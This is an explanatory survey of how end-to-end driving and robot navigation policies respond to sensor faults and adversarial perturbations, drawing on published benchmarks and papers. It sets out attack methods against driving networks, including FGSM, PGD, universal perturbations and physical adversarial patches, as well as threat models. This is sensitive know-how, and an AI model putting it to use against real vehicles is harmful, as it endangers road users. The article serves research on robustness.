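# Sensor errors and adversarial attacks on end-to-end driving and robot navigation

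## Two ways to drive: from raw sensor data and from a map

A self-driving car or mobile robot turns measurements of its surroundings into movement many times a second, and engineers build the software for this in two broad ways. In map-based navigation, separate programs estimate the vehicle's position on a map, mark obstacles on it, plan a path and follow that path. An end-to-end policy replaces most or all of these programs with one learned function, nearly always a neural network, that takes raw sensor data and returns motor commands or a short planned path. Engineers train the function as a whole, from recordings of human driving or by trial and error in a simulator.

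The end-to-end idea goes back at least to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small network called ALVINN to steer a vehicle. About fifteen years later, a radio-controlled car named DAVE still crashed roughly every 20 metres in complex surroundings, according to *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). In July 2026, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed dozens of end-to-end models for road driving.

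Both kinds of system depend on sensor measurements, which can be wrong. Dirt can cover a lens, or a laser beam can pass through a glass door. An attacker can also make a small change to the input, chosen to do the most harm, which researchers call an adversarial perturbation. How far either kind of error spreads through the system depends on how the software uses the measurements.

### Sensor data as numbers

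A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels produces about 6.2 million numbers per frame, and a car with eight such cameras has about 50 million to process. A pedestrian appears as a region of pixel values, and the software has to infer from the pattern that someone is there and how far away they are, since none of the numbers is a distance.

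A laser scan is a list of distances. The scanner sends light in known directions and measures how far it travels before something reflects it. Small robots usually carry a scanner that sweeps one flat ring or half ring and produces a short list, such as 2.31, 2.30, 2.28 metres, with one entry per direction. Cars carry lidar, which stacks many beams vertically and produces a cloud of three-dimensional points. Each distance has a physical meaning on its own, so a false entry of 0.4 metres creates a phantom obstacle 0.4 metres away, whereas a single false camera pixel means almost nothing until a network combines it with its neighbours.

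### One cycle of map-based navigation

A wheeled robot driving down an office corridor usually navigates in a series of steps, described in *Robot Navigation with Map-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2020). The first is localisation, in which a program builds a map from the sensor data while estimating the robot's position and speed on it. Given a destination, a path planner then searches the map for a route, typically with a shortest-path algorithm such as A*, and passes on a series of nearby goal points.

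The route doesn't account for new obstacles, such as a box left in the corridor that morning, so the system also keeps a cost map, a small grid centred on the robot in which each cell records whether the space is free. *Machine Learning Methods for Local Motion Planning* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) used an 84 by 84 grid, with 1 for an obstacle, 0 for free space and 0.5 for the planned route. A local planner then chooses the next movement. The classical planner in the paper's experiments samples pairs of forward speed and turning rate that the robot could physically carry out, scores each pair with a fixed cost function and picks the best.

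The last step is the controller, which converts that pair into wheel speeds. For a robot with two driven wheels a distance $b$ apart, forward speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$ require

$$v_{\text{left}} = v - \tfrac{1}{2}\omega b, \qquad v_{\text{right}} = v + \tfrac{1}{2}\omega b.$$

With $v = 0.4$ m/s, $\omega = 0.3$ rad/s and wheels 0.4 m apart, the left wheel runs at 0.34 m/s and the right at 0.46 m/s, so the robot curves left. Then a new scan arrives and the cycle repeats.

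Engineers can inspect the output of every stage. If the robot stops for no visible reason, the cost map will show the phantom obstacle. However, engineers have to tune a good deal by hand, such as top speeds and the margin around obstacles. On roads, the stored map usually shows lanes and junctions in detail. Some modular systems work without such a map, though they also split perception, planning and control into separate parts.

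### Five designs of end-to-end policy

NVIDIA's 2016 network has the simplest design, turning one image into one steering command. Bojarski and colleagues fed it frames from a single front camera 30 times a second, and it returned $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres, so a bend with a 50-metre radius gives 0.02. They chose the inverse because the radius becomes infinite on a straight road, whereas $1/r$ passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns. Training adjusted about 250,000 parameters to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the human driver's steering over some 72 hours of recorded driving. Good drivers seldom leave the middle of the lane, so the recordings held few examples of recovery. The team therefore added shifted and rotated images, paired with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical local drive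 in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

Four years later, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) described a successor that instead output a trajectory for a separate control system to steer along. The best version used one camera, with no lidar, radar or map, and averaged about 500 km of highway between human takeovers. In most later designs, the network similarly outputs waypoints, positions that the car should reach over the next few seconds, and a conventional controller turns them into steering and throttle. This is often a PID controller, which computes a command from the current error $e$ (say, the angle between the car's heading and the direction to the waypoints), its sum over time and its rate of change: $K_p e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\, de/dt$.

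A network that outputs a single path has trouble when several are reasonable. If half the recorded drivers passed a parked van on the left and half on the right, the average of their paths runs into the van. Scoring a fixed set of candidate paths avoids this. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) divides such planners into five stages. An encoder turns the camera images into a feature map of the scene from above. The planner then loads its candidate paths, which don't depend on the scene. One or more learned heads score every candidate, and the planner picks the highest-scoring one. The fifth stage, a geometric check that the chosen path is safe, is missing from all four planners the paper examines. Three of them score between 4,096 and 16,384 candidates, and the fourth refines a small set of anchor paths in two steps before scoring. Some heads predict collisions or departures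 from the road, but these predictions are learned and come from the same feature map, so a corrupted image corrupts them too.

Vision-language-action models are networks trained on images and text and then adapted to driving. Such a model can write out its reasoning about a scene as well as produce a path. Yang and colleagues explain that these models often represent the path as tokens, the discrete units in which language models produce text, so training on expert driving resembles training on sentences. Many of the models in their survey build on networks with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger networks take longer to run. They cite a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to output for NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, during which a car at 100 km/h travels almost three metres.

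Small robots can drive with much simpler systems. The end-to-end policy of Xu and colleagues takes a laser scan as a list of distances, adds the direction to a goal point one metre ahead, passes both through two layers of 512 units and returns a forward speed and a turning rate every 0.2 seconds. It has no cost map and does not explicitly search for a free path. A conventional planner still supplied the goal direction, which a fully mapless system would take straight from the destination. After training in 250 simulated obstacle courses, the policy crossed 50 unfamiliar ones about ten seconds faster than the classical local planner, but it was worse at avoiding collisions and had a lower success rate. When the team instead used a network to adjust the classical planner's settings, the robot gained about as much speed and kept clear of obstacles.

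### End-to-end as a matter of degree

Authors use the label loosely. Chen and colleagues call their robot system end-to-end although its network replaces only the local planner and receives a finished cost map. Road driving has the same spread. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, went through the agents with open-source code that teams had entered in the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition in simulation. All nine use colour cameras. They differ in nearly everything else:

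| Agent | Year | Lidar | Route command ("turn right") | GPS targets | Outputs waypoints | Outputs controls directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | 2023 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| InterFuser | 2023 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| LAV | 2022 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| TCP | 2022 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| NEAT | 2021 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rails | 2021 | no | yes | no | no | yes |
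| LBC | 2020 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| IA | 2020 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| CILRS | 2019 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Seven of the nine compare the car's position with GPS targets along the route, and six output waypoints and leave the steering to a controller. In NEAT and TCP, if the predicted waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target, a hand-written rule discards them and steers towards the target. Wong and colleagues found that such parts can cancel an error that an attacker has induced in the network, which makes them important for safety.

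Industry was moving the same way in 2026. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a Japanese business report on an industry summit that September, covers a talk by Matt Cragun of NVIDIA on Alpamayo 2 Super, a vision-language-action model with 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA shrinks it to about 2 billion for use in a car, where the model and a classical system each propose a path. An arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one. A car that its maker calls "end-to-end" may therefore still have a second system that can override the network. Cragun was presenting a platform for carmakers, so the talk is evidence of how a leading supplier thinks such cars should work, not of how many are on the road. Published road tests don't show this either. Yang and colleagues find them scarce and hard to compare, because vehicles, sensors and routes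 all differ.

### CARLA and the driving score

Most of the evidence on perturbed driving comes from simulation or recorded scenes. CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban traffic. Its Leaderboard tests an agent on set routes through towns, suburbs and freeways, in varied weather, with merging traffic, pedestrians and emergency vehicles. The test is closed-loop, meaning that each action the policy takes changes what its sensors record next.

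The main result is the driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the version that Wong and colleagues used, each infraction multiplies the factor by a fixed number: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. An agent that finishes the route but hits one car and runs one red light scores

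$$100 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 42.$$

An agent that stops after 42% of the route without an infraction also scores 42. So when an attack lowers the driving score, readers can't tell from the score alone whether the car crashed or stood still.

Multiplying penalties also meant that an agent could score higher by stopping early. Under the old rule, an agent that hits one vehicle in every fifth of the route has 14.4 points after two fifths and only 7.8 at the end. Competitors noticed this, and in March 2025 the CARLA organisers changed the formula. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the penalty factor as $1/(1 + \sum_j c_j n_j)$, where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is 0.7 for a vehicle collision and 0.4 for a red light. The same agent now gains by finishing the route, going from 16.7 points after two fifths to 22.2 at the end. The drive that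 used to score 42 now scores $100/2.1 \approx 47.6$, so a driving score means little without the leaderboard version.

Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes, also multiplies the penalties but has its own two scoring protocols. The model Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the protocol that includes a penalty for slow driving in the score and 73.86 under the one that reports speed separately.

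### NAVSIM and open-loop tests

An open-loop test uses recorded scenes, so the policy's output does not change what it sees next. The oldest measure is displacement error, the distance between the policy's path and the one the human driver took. It counts a safe path on the other side of an obstacle as a large error, and a model can score well on it without any information about the road. On nuScenes, a popular dataset in which about three quarters of the scenes involve driving straight ahead, a network that received only the car's own motion and no images matched the best displacement errors.

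Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, built a middle way. The policy receives real camera images and lidar from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and a formula scores the outcome between 0 and 1:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

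NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user and 0.5 after one with a static object. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The remaining terms reward progress along the route (EP), a safe time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A safe and smooth path that makes 80% of the possible progress scores $(4 + 5 + 2)/12 \approx 0.92$. An at-fault collision with a cyclist makes the score 0 regardless of the other terms. The team also removed easy scenes. Holding speed and direction constant scored 79% on the full dataset but 22% on the remaining scenes, where human drivers scored 95%.

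By 2026 the better models had nearly caught up with that human figure, and most of the scores that Yang and colleagues collected are close to 90. The second version of the benchmark is harder. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage, which uses synthetic camera images rendered in advance from positions around the point the human driver had reached after four seconds. The policy plans again from each position, and its scores are averaged, with the most weight on the positions nearest to where its own first path ended. This average is multiplied by the first-stage score, so 0.9 in the first stage and 0.7 in the second give 0.63. The extended score adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and it waives any penalty that the human driver also incurred. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (November 2026) applies the extended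 score in one stage to a set of scenes called navtest and in two stages to a harder set, navhard. The two navhard results in the survey by Yang and colleagues are 40.1 and 52.0.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such scores predict driving by comparing published results from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Across eight models, the two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, whereas displacement error showed no significant relation to the driving score in a set of seven. These samples are tiny, and some models ranked differently on the two benchmarks. SafeDrive, the most cautious model, came third of eight on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute to penalties for slowness. Cao and colleagues used a larger sample of 83 planners. Their two-stage score accounted for about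 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for a single stage and almost none for displacement error. But those planners received a map and the true positions of all objects instead of camera images, so the agreement covers planning mistakes and may not extend to wrong paths caused by faulty images.

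## Random error and worst-case perturbation

Equally large errors in two camera frames can lead to very different steering. Random errors mostly cancel out inside a network, but errors chosen to target that network can all push its output in the same direction. Researchers therefore classify errors by who or what chooses them, and from which set of possible errors.

Sensor noise is the random variation in every measurement, even from healthy equipment. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, trace it to several physical causes. Light arrives in discrete particles, so the count at each pixel fluctuates. Dim scenes add noise, and bit errors can turn single pixels into specks. Natural corruption comes from the weather, the lighting or the equipment, such as fog, frost on the lens or blur from fast movement. An adversarial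 perturbation comes from a deliberate search through a set of allowed changes for one that misleads the network, whereas nobody selects noise or fog for that purpose. The perturbation can be too small to see.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also write the difference as two formulas for an image classifier $f$, a network that names the object in an image $x$ with true label $y$. Robustness to corruption is an average over corruptions $c$, weighted by how often they occur:

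$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big].$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over every added change $\delta$ smaller than a limit $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y).$$

A change that almost never arises by chance barely affects the average, but it can determine the minimum by itself. As written, the second formula applies one $\delta$ to all images. Most attacks compute a separate $\delta$ for each image, which gives the attacker more freedom.

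### The attacker's problem

For a driving policy $\pi$ that turns an image $x$ into a command or a path, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in S} \|\pi(x+\delta) - \pi(x)\|, \qquad S = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th number in the image and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Bouzidi and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255 of the brightness range, so a pixel value of 120 could change to any value from 112 to 128. Other budgets limit the total size of the change or the number of pixels that may change.

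Most attackers want a particular mistake, so they replace the distance in the formula with a loss $L$, a function that grows as the output approaches their goal. Wong and colleagues searched for patterns that stop a car by pulling the predicted waypoints back towards its own position, and for patterns that steer it by producing a chosen speed and steering angle. Bouzidi and colleagues combined rewards for driving ahead regardless of traffic, drifting sideways and braking suddenly. The formal definition in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) only requires the attacker to move the path by more than a set threshold. This condition is weak because a path that shifts into an empty lane can meet it without endangering anyone.

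### A linear policy

A simple linear policy shows how much it matters that an attacker chooses the error in each pixel. Suppose the steering command is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values and every weight is either $+c$ or $-c$. The attacker raises each value with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers each value with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. Each change adds $c\varepsilon$ to the command, for a total of $nc\varepsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why tiny changes can have large effects.

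Now suppose each value independently goes up or down by $\varepsilon$ with equal probability. Most of the contributions cancel, and the command typically moves by about $\sqrt{n}\,c\varepsilon$. The worst-case change is therefore about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the typical random one, although every pixel value changes by $\varepsilon$ in both.

NVIDIA's 2016 steering network takes an image of 66 by 200 pixels with three values each, so $n = 39{,}600$ and the ratio is about 199. Let the command be $1/r$, as in that network, and let $\varepsilon$ be one brightness level out of 255. If $c$ is one millionth, chosen for easy arithmetic, the attack adds 0.0396 to the command, which turns a straight course into a bend with a radius of 25 metres. Random signs add about 0.0002, which gives a bend with a radius of five kilometres. They would match the attack's effect only if all 39,600 signs happened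 to be the ones the attack uses.

The ratio of the worst-case change to the typical random change grows with the number of inputs. If a policy weighted all its inputs equally, the ratio would be about 2,500 for a full 1920 by 1080 colour image and 27 for a laser scan with 720 distances. Real policies weight their inputs unequally, and with weights $w_i$ the worst case is $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ and the typical random change is $\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. If a policy relies on only 400 of its inputs, equally weighted, the ratio falls to 20.

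The $\sqrt{n}$ rule also assumes that errors in different pixels are independent. A smear on the lens darkens neighbouring pixels together, so its effects may not cancel, and natural corruption can do far more harm than the rule predicts. Rare draws of random noise matter too, because a camera delivers many frames. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) considers a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs. For 1% of random draws to change its answer, the noise must still be at least 15 times larger than the worst-case perturbation, compared with 50 times for a typical draw.

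### From one gradient step to many

A neural network has no single list of weights from input to output. At any given image, however, it has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value rises. Software computes it with backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the gradient as if it were the list of weights and moves every pixel value by the full budget:

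$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x)).$$

For a linear model, the worst case is to change every pixel by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction increases the model's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

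They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because these networks behave almost linearly. The evidence is mixed. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at boundaries, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the pieces along a straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The two ends lay on different pieces, and the line crossed more boundaries than lines in random directions did, which contradicts the linear explanation's assumption. NVIDIA's steering network isn't linear either. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017) describes its five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and three fully connected layers.

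Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the $\sqrt{n}$ ratio holds approximately under a milder assumption, that the classifier's boundaries between classes are nearly flat around the image. They also predicted that an attacker who can search only $m$ random directions out of $n$ would need a change about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the size of the smallest one that works. In tests on four combinations of network and dataset, the average results were within 10% of this prediction. An attacker who controls only 1% of the directions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see. These results are for image classifiers, whose answer changes abruptly at a boundary. A planner that scores a fixed set of paths has similar boundaries, but a network that outputs a steering angle does not, so the figures may not apply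 to it.

Since the gradient changes along the way, attackers usually take several small steps and recompute it after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta^{(t)}))\big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ cuts any change that exceeds the budget back to $\varepsilon$. Bouzidi and colleagues took 20 steps of 2/255 within their limit of 8/255. Attackers often start from a random point in the allowed set. A random start is necessary if the loss is the squared distance from the policy's original output, because the gradient of that loss is zero at the unchanged image and the search would stay there.

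In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients won't do much better. This is decent evidence that PGD is a strong test, but it doesn't always find the worst case, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a policy is safe. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that computing the exact worst case is intractable in general. They count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

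### One pattern for many images

Bouzidi and colleagues needed one to two seconds to compute a perturbation for one frame, and a driving camera may deliver 30 frames per second. An attacker can avoid this delay by preparing a single pattern that works on most images, called a universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns from a set of 10,000 images. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest extra change that would do so, then shrank the result to fit the allowed limit. With a limit of 10 brightness levels, the patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network.

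In the same study, a universal pattern fooled one network on 85% of images, while random noise of the same total size, about 4% of a typical image's, fooled it on 10%. Some patterns also transferred between networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of five other networks.

A patch is confined to part of the image but can have any colours there. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, searched for a patch $p$ that makes a classifier report a chosen label $\hat{y}$ wherever it appears:

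$$p^* = \arg\max_p \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

The operator $A$ pastes the patch into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size. The average covers many images, locations and transformations, so the patch can't depend on one background. In a demonstration, a network identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but reported a toaster with 99% confidence when a printed sticker of the patch was placed beside the banana.

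Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the averaging, which they call expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). A perturbation computed for a single view often stops working when the camera moves or the light changes, so they sampled new viewpoints, lighting and camera noise at every step and followed the average gradient. They used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it a rifle. The classifier did so in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied angles, and labelled it a turtle in two. Fooling a classifier across a wider range of viewpoints generally requires a larger perturbation.

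A roadside patch grows and changes shape in a car's camera images as the car approaches. To account for this, Wong and colleagues drove the target agent through the chosen place several times in the simulator and recorded its camera images. They then projected the patch into each image at the correct size and angle, with varied colours and some blur. This optimises the patch only for approaches like the recorded ones, so a car in another lane or at another time of day is harder to attack.

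### What the attacker knows and can reach

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses these properties to classify attacks on AI systems. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks this access and either queries the system many times to see how it responds or develops the perturbation on a substitute network and hopes it transfers to the target. Zeng and colleagues consider repeated queries too slow for a moving car and note that transferred attacks weaken when the substitute differs from the target.

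Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. Zeng and colleagues assume an attacker who can compute gradients through the Transformer that processes the image but doesn't know the weights of the module that plans the path. Wong and colleagues describe their attacker as having white-box access to the vision model but no access to the controller, the GPS rules or the other sensors. That is a grey-box attack on the car as a whole, so a label like "white-box" means little unless it is clear which part of the system it covers.

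An attacker's access matters as much as their knowledge. With digital access, an attacker can change each pixel separately after the camera has recorded the image. Such an attacker might also be able to send false steering commands, so digital attacks are often more useful for measuring a network's sensitivity than for predicting what criminals will do. An attacker can instead interfere with the signal that reaches a sensor, for instance by shining light into a camera, but physics limits the patterns this can produce. Changing the scene requires no access to the car. A printed patch is enough, but it has to work through the lens, in the available light and from a changing distance.

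### Borderline cases

If a shop's sticker on a lamp post happens to make a policy swerve, it is a natural corruption, because nobody picked it for that effect. If someone tests hundreds of stickers on a copy of the network and puts up the most harmful one, the same sticker is an adversarial patch. Gilmer and colleagues likewise hold that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like. In practice, the difference is frequency, since an attacker can put the harmful sticker at every junction. Gilmer and colleagues also point out that wind can blow over a stop sign and a vandal can knock one down without knowing anything about machine learning; the car has to cope with the missing sign in either case.

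Glare from a low sun can change pixels by more than 100 brightness levels, far outside a budget of 8, so a policy that withstands every perturbation within the budget may still fail at sunset. An engineer can also search natural conditions for the worst case. Simulating every position of the sun and reporting the one with the worst steering solves the attacker's problem over a different set $S$, even though each frame could occur by chance.

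An adversarial change doesn't have to be invisible, so a conspicuous patch also counts. Wong and colleagues assume that no human is involved in the driving, so their attacker has no reason to hide the patch. Brown and colleagues note that people who notice a patch may take it for art. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could exploit only with an undetectable change and found no compelling example. The pixel budget is also a poor measure of visibility. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it can change pixel values at sharp edges by far more than 8 levels.

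## Ordinary sensor faults

Cameras and lidar often deliver bad data without any attacker. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight camera faults for training and testing, including mud, motion blur, low light and blackout, and five lidar faults, including a blocked wedge of the scan and false points from dust. Some faults spoil the whole frame and others only a small region, and some last longer than others. In recent tests of end-to-end policies, where a fault occurred and how long it lasted often mattered more than how strong it was.

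### Dirt and glare over a hazard

Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, put the same simulated dirt or glare in two places: over the nearest road user in the car's path, or at the same height on the far side of the image. They used 691 moments from nuScenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist ahead, and counted a collision if the planned path overlapped that road user's recorded position at any time in the next five seconds. For AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model that reads three front cameras, the results were:

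| Condition | Plans that collide |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 16.1% |
| Dirt over the hazard | 20.9% |
| Same dirt elsewhere | 16.9% |
| Strong glare over the hazard, all four input frames | 20.9% |
| Strong glare over the hazard, latest frame only | 16.6% |
| Fog | 20.2% |
| Rain | 16.6% |

In 92% of the cases where the model's plan led to a collision only when dirt hid the hazard, that plan went farther than the one for the clean image, as if the road were empty.

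On clean images, 16% of plans collided, nearly all by continuing at the current speed into a car that the human driver had stopped behind. First contact typically came 4.5 seconds into the plan, and a real car would replan many times before then. Within the first three seconds, only 0.6% of clean plans collided, and dirt over the hazard made no significant difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model ignores missing information, but only weak evidence of how many extra crashes would result.

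Another model, Qwen-Drive, slowed down when dirt hid the hazard, and its collision rate in the main set of scenes barely changed. But in real night recordings, its collision rate was 9 percentage points higher when dirt covered the hazard than when dirt was elsewhere. Fog raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 8.7 points in the main set but had no effect in a second set, so the fog result may depend on which scenes the researchers chose.

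Performance can also drop abruptly as a fault gets stronger. In one scene from *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a planner's NAVSIM score fell gradually from 94.4 to 86.4 as the blur grew to a radius of 5. At radius 6, the planned path left the drivable area and the score dropped to zero. The researchers picked a scene where this planner fails and their own doesn't, so the example shows how a failure can develop but not how common such failures are.

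### Brief and lasting faults

AutoVLA reads four frames covering the last 1.5 seconds. Glare in the latest frame alone hardly changed its collision rate, because three clean frames still showed the hazard. Glare in all four frames raised the rate by 4.8 points. A policy that reads only the current frame, like NVIDIA's 2016 network, has no earlier frames to use, but a bad frame determines its output only until the next one arrives. At 20 km/h and 30 frames per second, the car moves about 19 cm in that time.

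When there is a delay, the planner bases every command on an old view of the road. *SWIFT* (2026) describes a planner whose commands reached the simulated car late. Its driving score on Bench2Drive was 75.6 when commands arrived 0.1 seconds after the images they were based on, 50.2 at half a second, and 11.3 at a full second, when fewer than 1% of the runs succeeded. The images were sharp, so a check of image quality would not have detected the delay.

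A dead camera is a lasting fault, and its effect depends on which camera fails. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports on BridgeAD, a planner that normally strayed 0.59 m from the human driver's path on nuScenes and collided in 0.09% of cases. With only the front view, the path error was 0.68 m and the collision rate 0.22%. With blank images, they were 2.76 m and 1.83%. The planner still avoided collisions in about 98% of cases with blank images, probably because most nuScenes scenes involve driving straight ahead. This may also partly explain the small loss with only the front view, since side cameras are most useful at junctions and in lane changes.

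### A moved camera

A knocked camera mount stays out of position until someone repairs it. Planners with several cameras usually rely on calibration, the stored position and angle of each camera, to work out where objects in an image are in space. After a knock, the image shifts, but the planner still uses the old calibration.

Most published tests simulate something slightly different. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, compared planners on nuScenes images re-rendered as if all the cameras had moved. Their average path errors, in metres, were:

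| Planner | Original cameras | Tilted by 5° | 1 m higher | 1 m forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.27 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.46 | 1.57 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 7.10 |

World4Drive was the most accurate of the four with the cameras in their original positions, but moving them a metre forward made it by far the worst and raised its collision rate from 0.26% to 6.4%.

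Hashimoto and colleagues then looked for the cause in their own modified version of World4Drive, which had an error of 6.61 m after the forward shift. They kept the shifted images but gave the old, now incorrect camera positions to the part of the network that computes positions in space. The error fell to 0.51 m, almost the same as with unmoved cameras. The network had apparently adapted so closely to one set of camera positions that correct but unfamiliar values increased the error more than the changed view did.

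This swap resembles an unnoticed knock to the camera, but a knock usually turns the camera as well as shifting it. The researchers tried the swap only for the forward shift, which leaves distant parts of the scene nearly unchanged, so the result doesn't show that knocks are fairly harmless.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved a published object detector to a vehicle with five differently placed cameras. Even with the correct calibration, its mean average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, was 0.041. Correcting assumptions about the original cameras that remained in the network raised the score to 0.420 without retraining.

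Other tests corrupt the stored camera calibration without changing the images. *MapLightning* (2026) did this to systems that draw a map of the lanes from camera images, which is one task within driving. A method that uses calibration to project images onto the ground fell from 26.7 points to 12.8 with the largest errors in camera angle and to 7.5 with the largest errors in position. MapLightning stayed at 35.3 because it doesn't use the stored camera positions and angles. Physically knocking a camera out of place would also shift its images, which this test did not do.

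Judging a planner by how little its output changes can also mislead, because a planner that uses no cameras is unaffected by camera faults but may drive badly. In the comparison by Hashimoto and colleagues, AD-MLP, a network that receives only the car's own motion, had a path error of 0.29 m under every camera shift, lower than any planner with cameras. *Bridging Past and Future* reports that the same design scored 18 in closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive and completed no route successfully.

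### Faults on a real car

DeepTest, presented by Tian, Pei and colleagues in 2018, was an early method for finding such failures. It added rain, fog, blur and small shifts to recorded road images and compared a network's steering before and after. Since the road was the same, a large change in steering counted as an error, so nobody had to label the correct angle. It found thousands of these errors in three networks from a public steering competition. The test was open-loop, so it couldn't show which errors would have led to a crash.

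Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how well this kind of offline test predicts what happens on the road. They built a steering network modelled on NVIDIA's and measured its steering error on corrupted recorded images. They then ran it on a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars, while a computer applied the same corruptions to the live camera images.

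The offline error correlated only moderately with failures on the road (rank correlation 0.56), and none of the five worst cases offline were among the five worst on the road. For example, strong JPEG compression made the car oversteer and fail. Histogram equalisation, which spreads out an image's brightness values, caused almost twice the average offline error, but the car finished the route with jerky steering.

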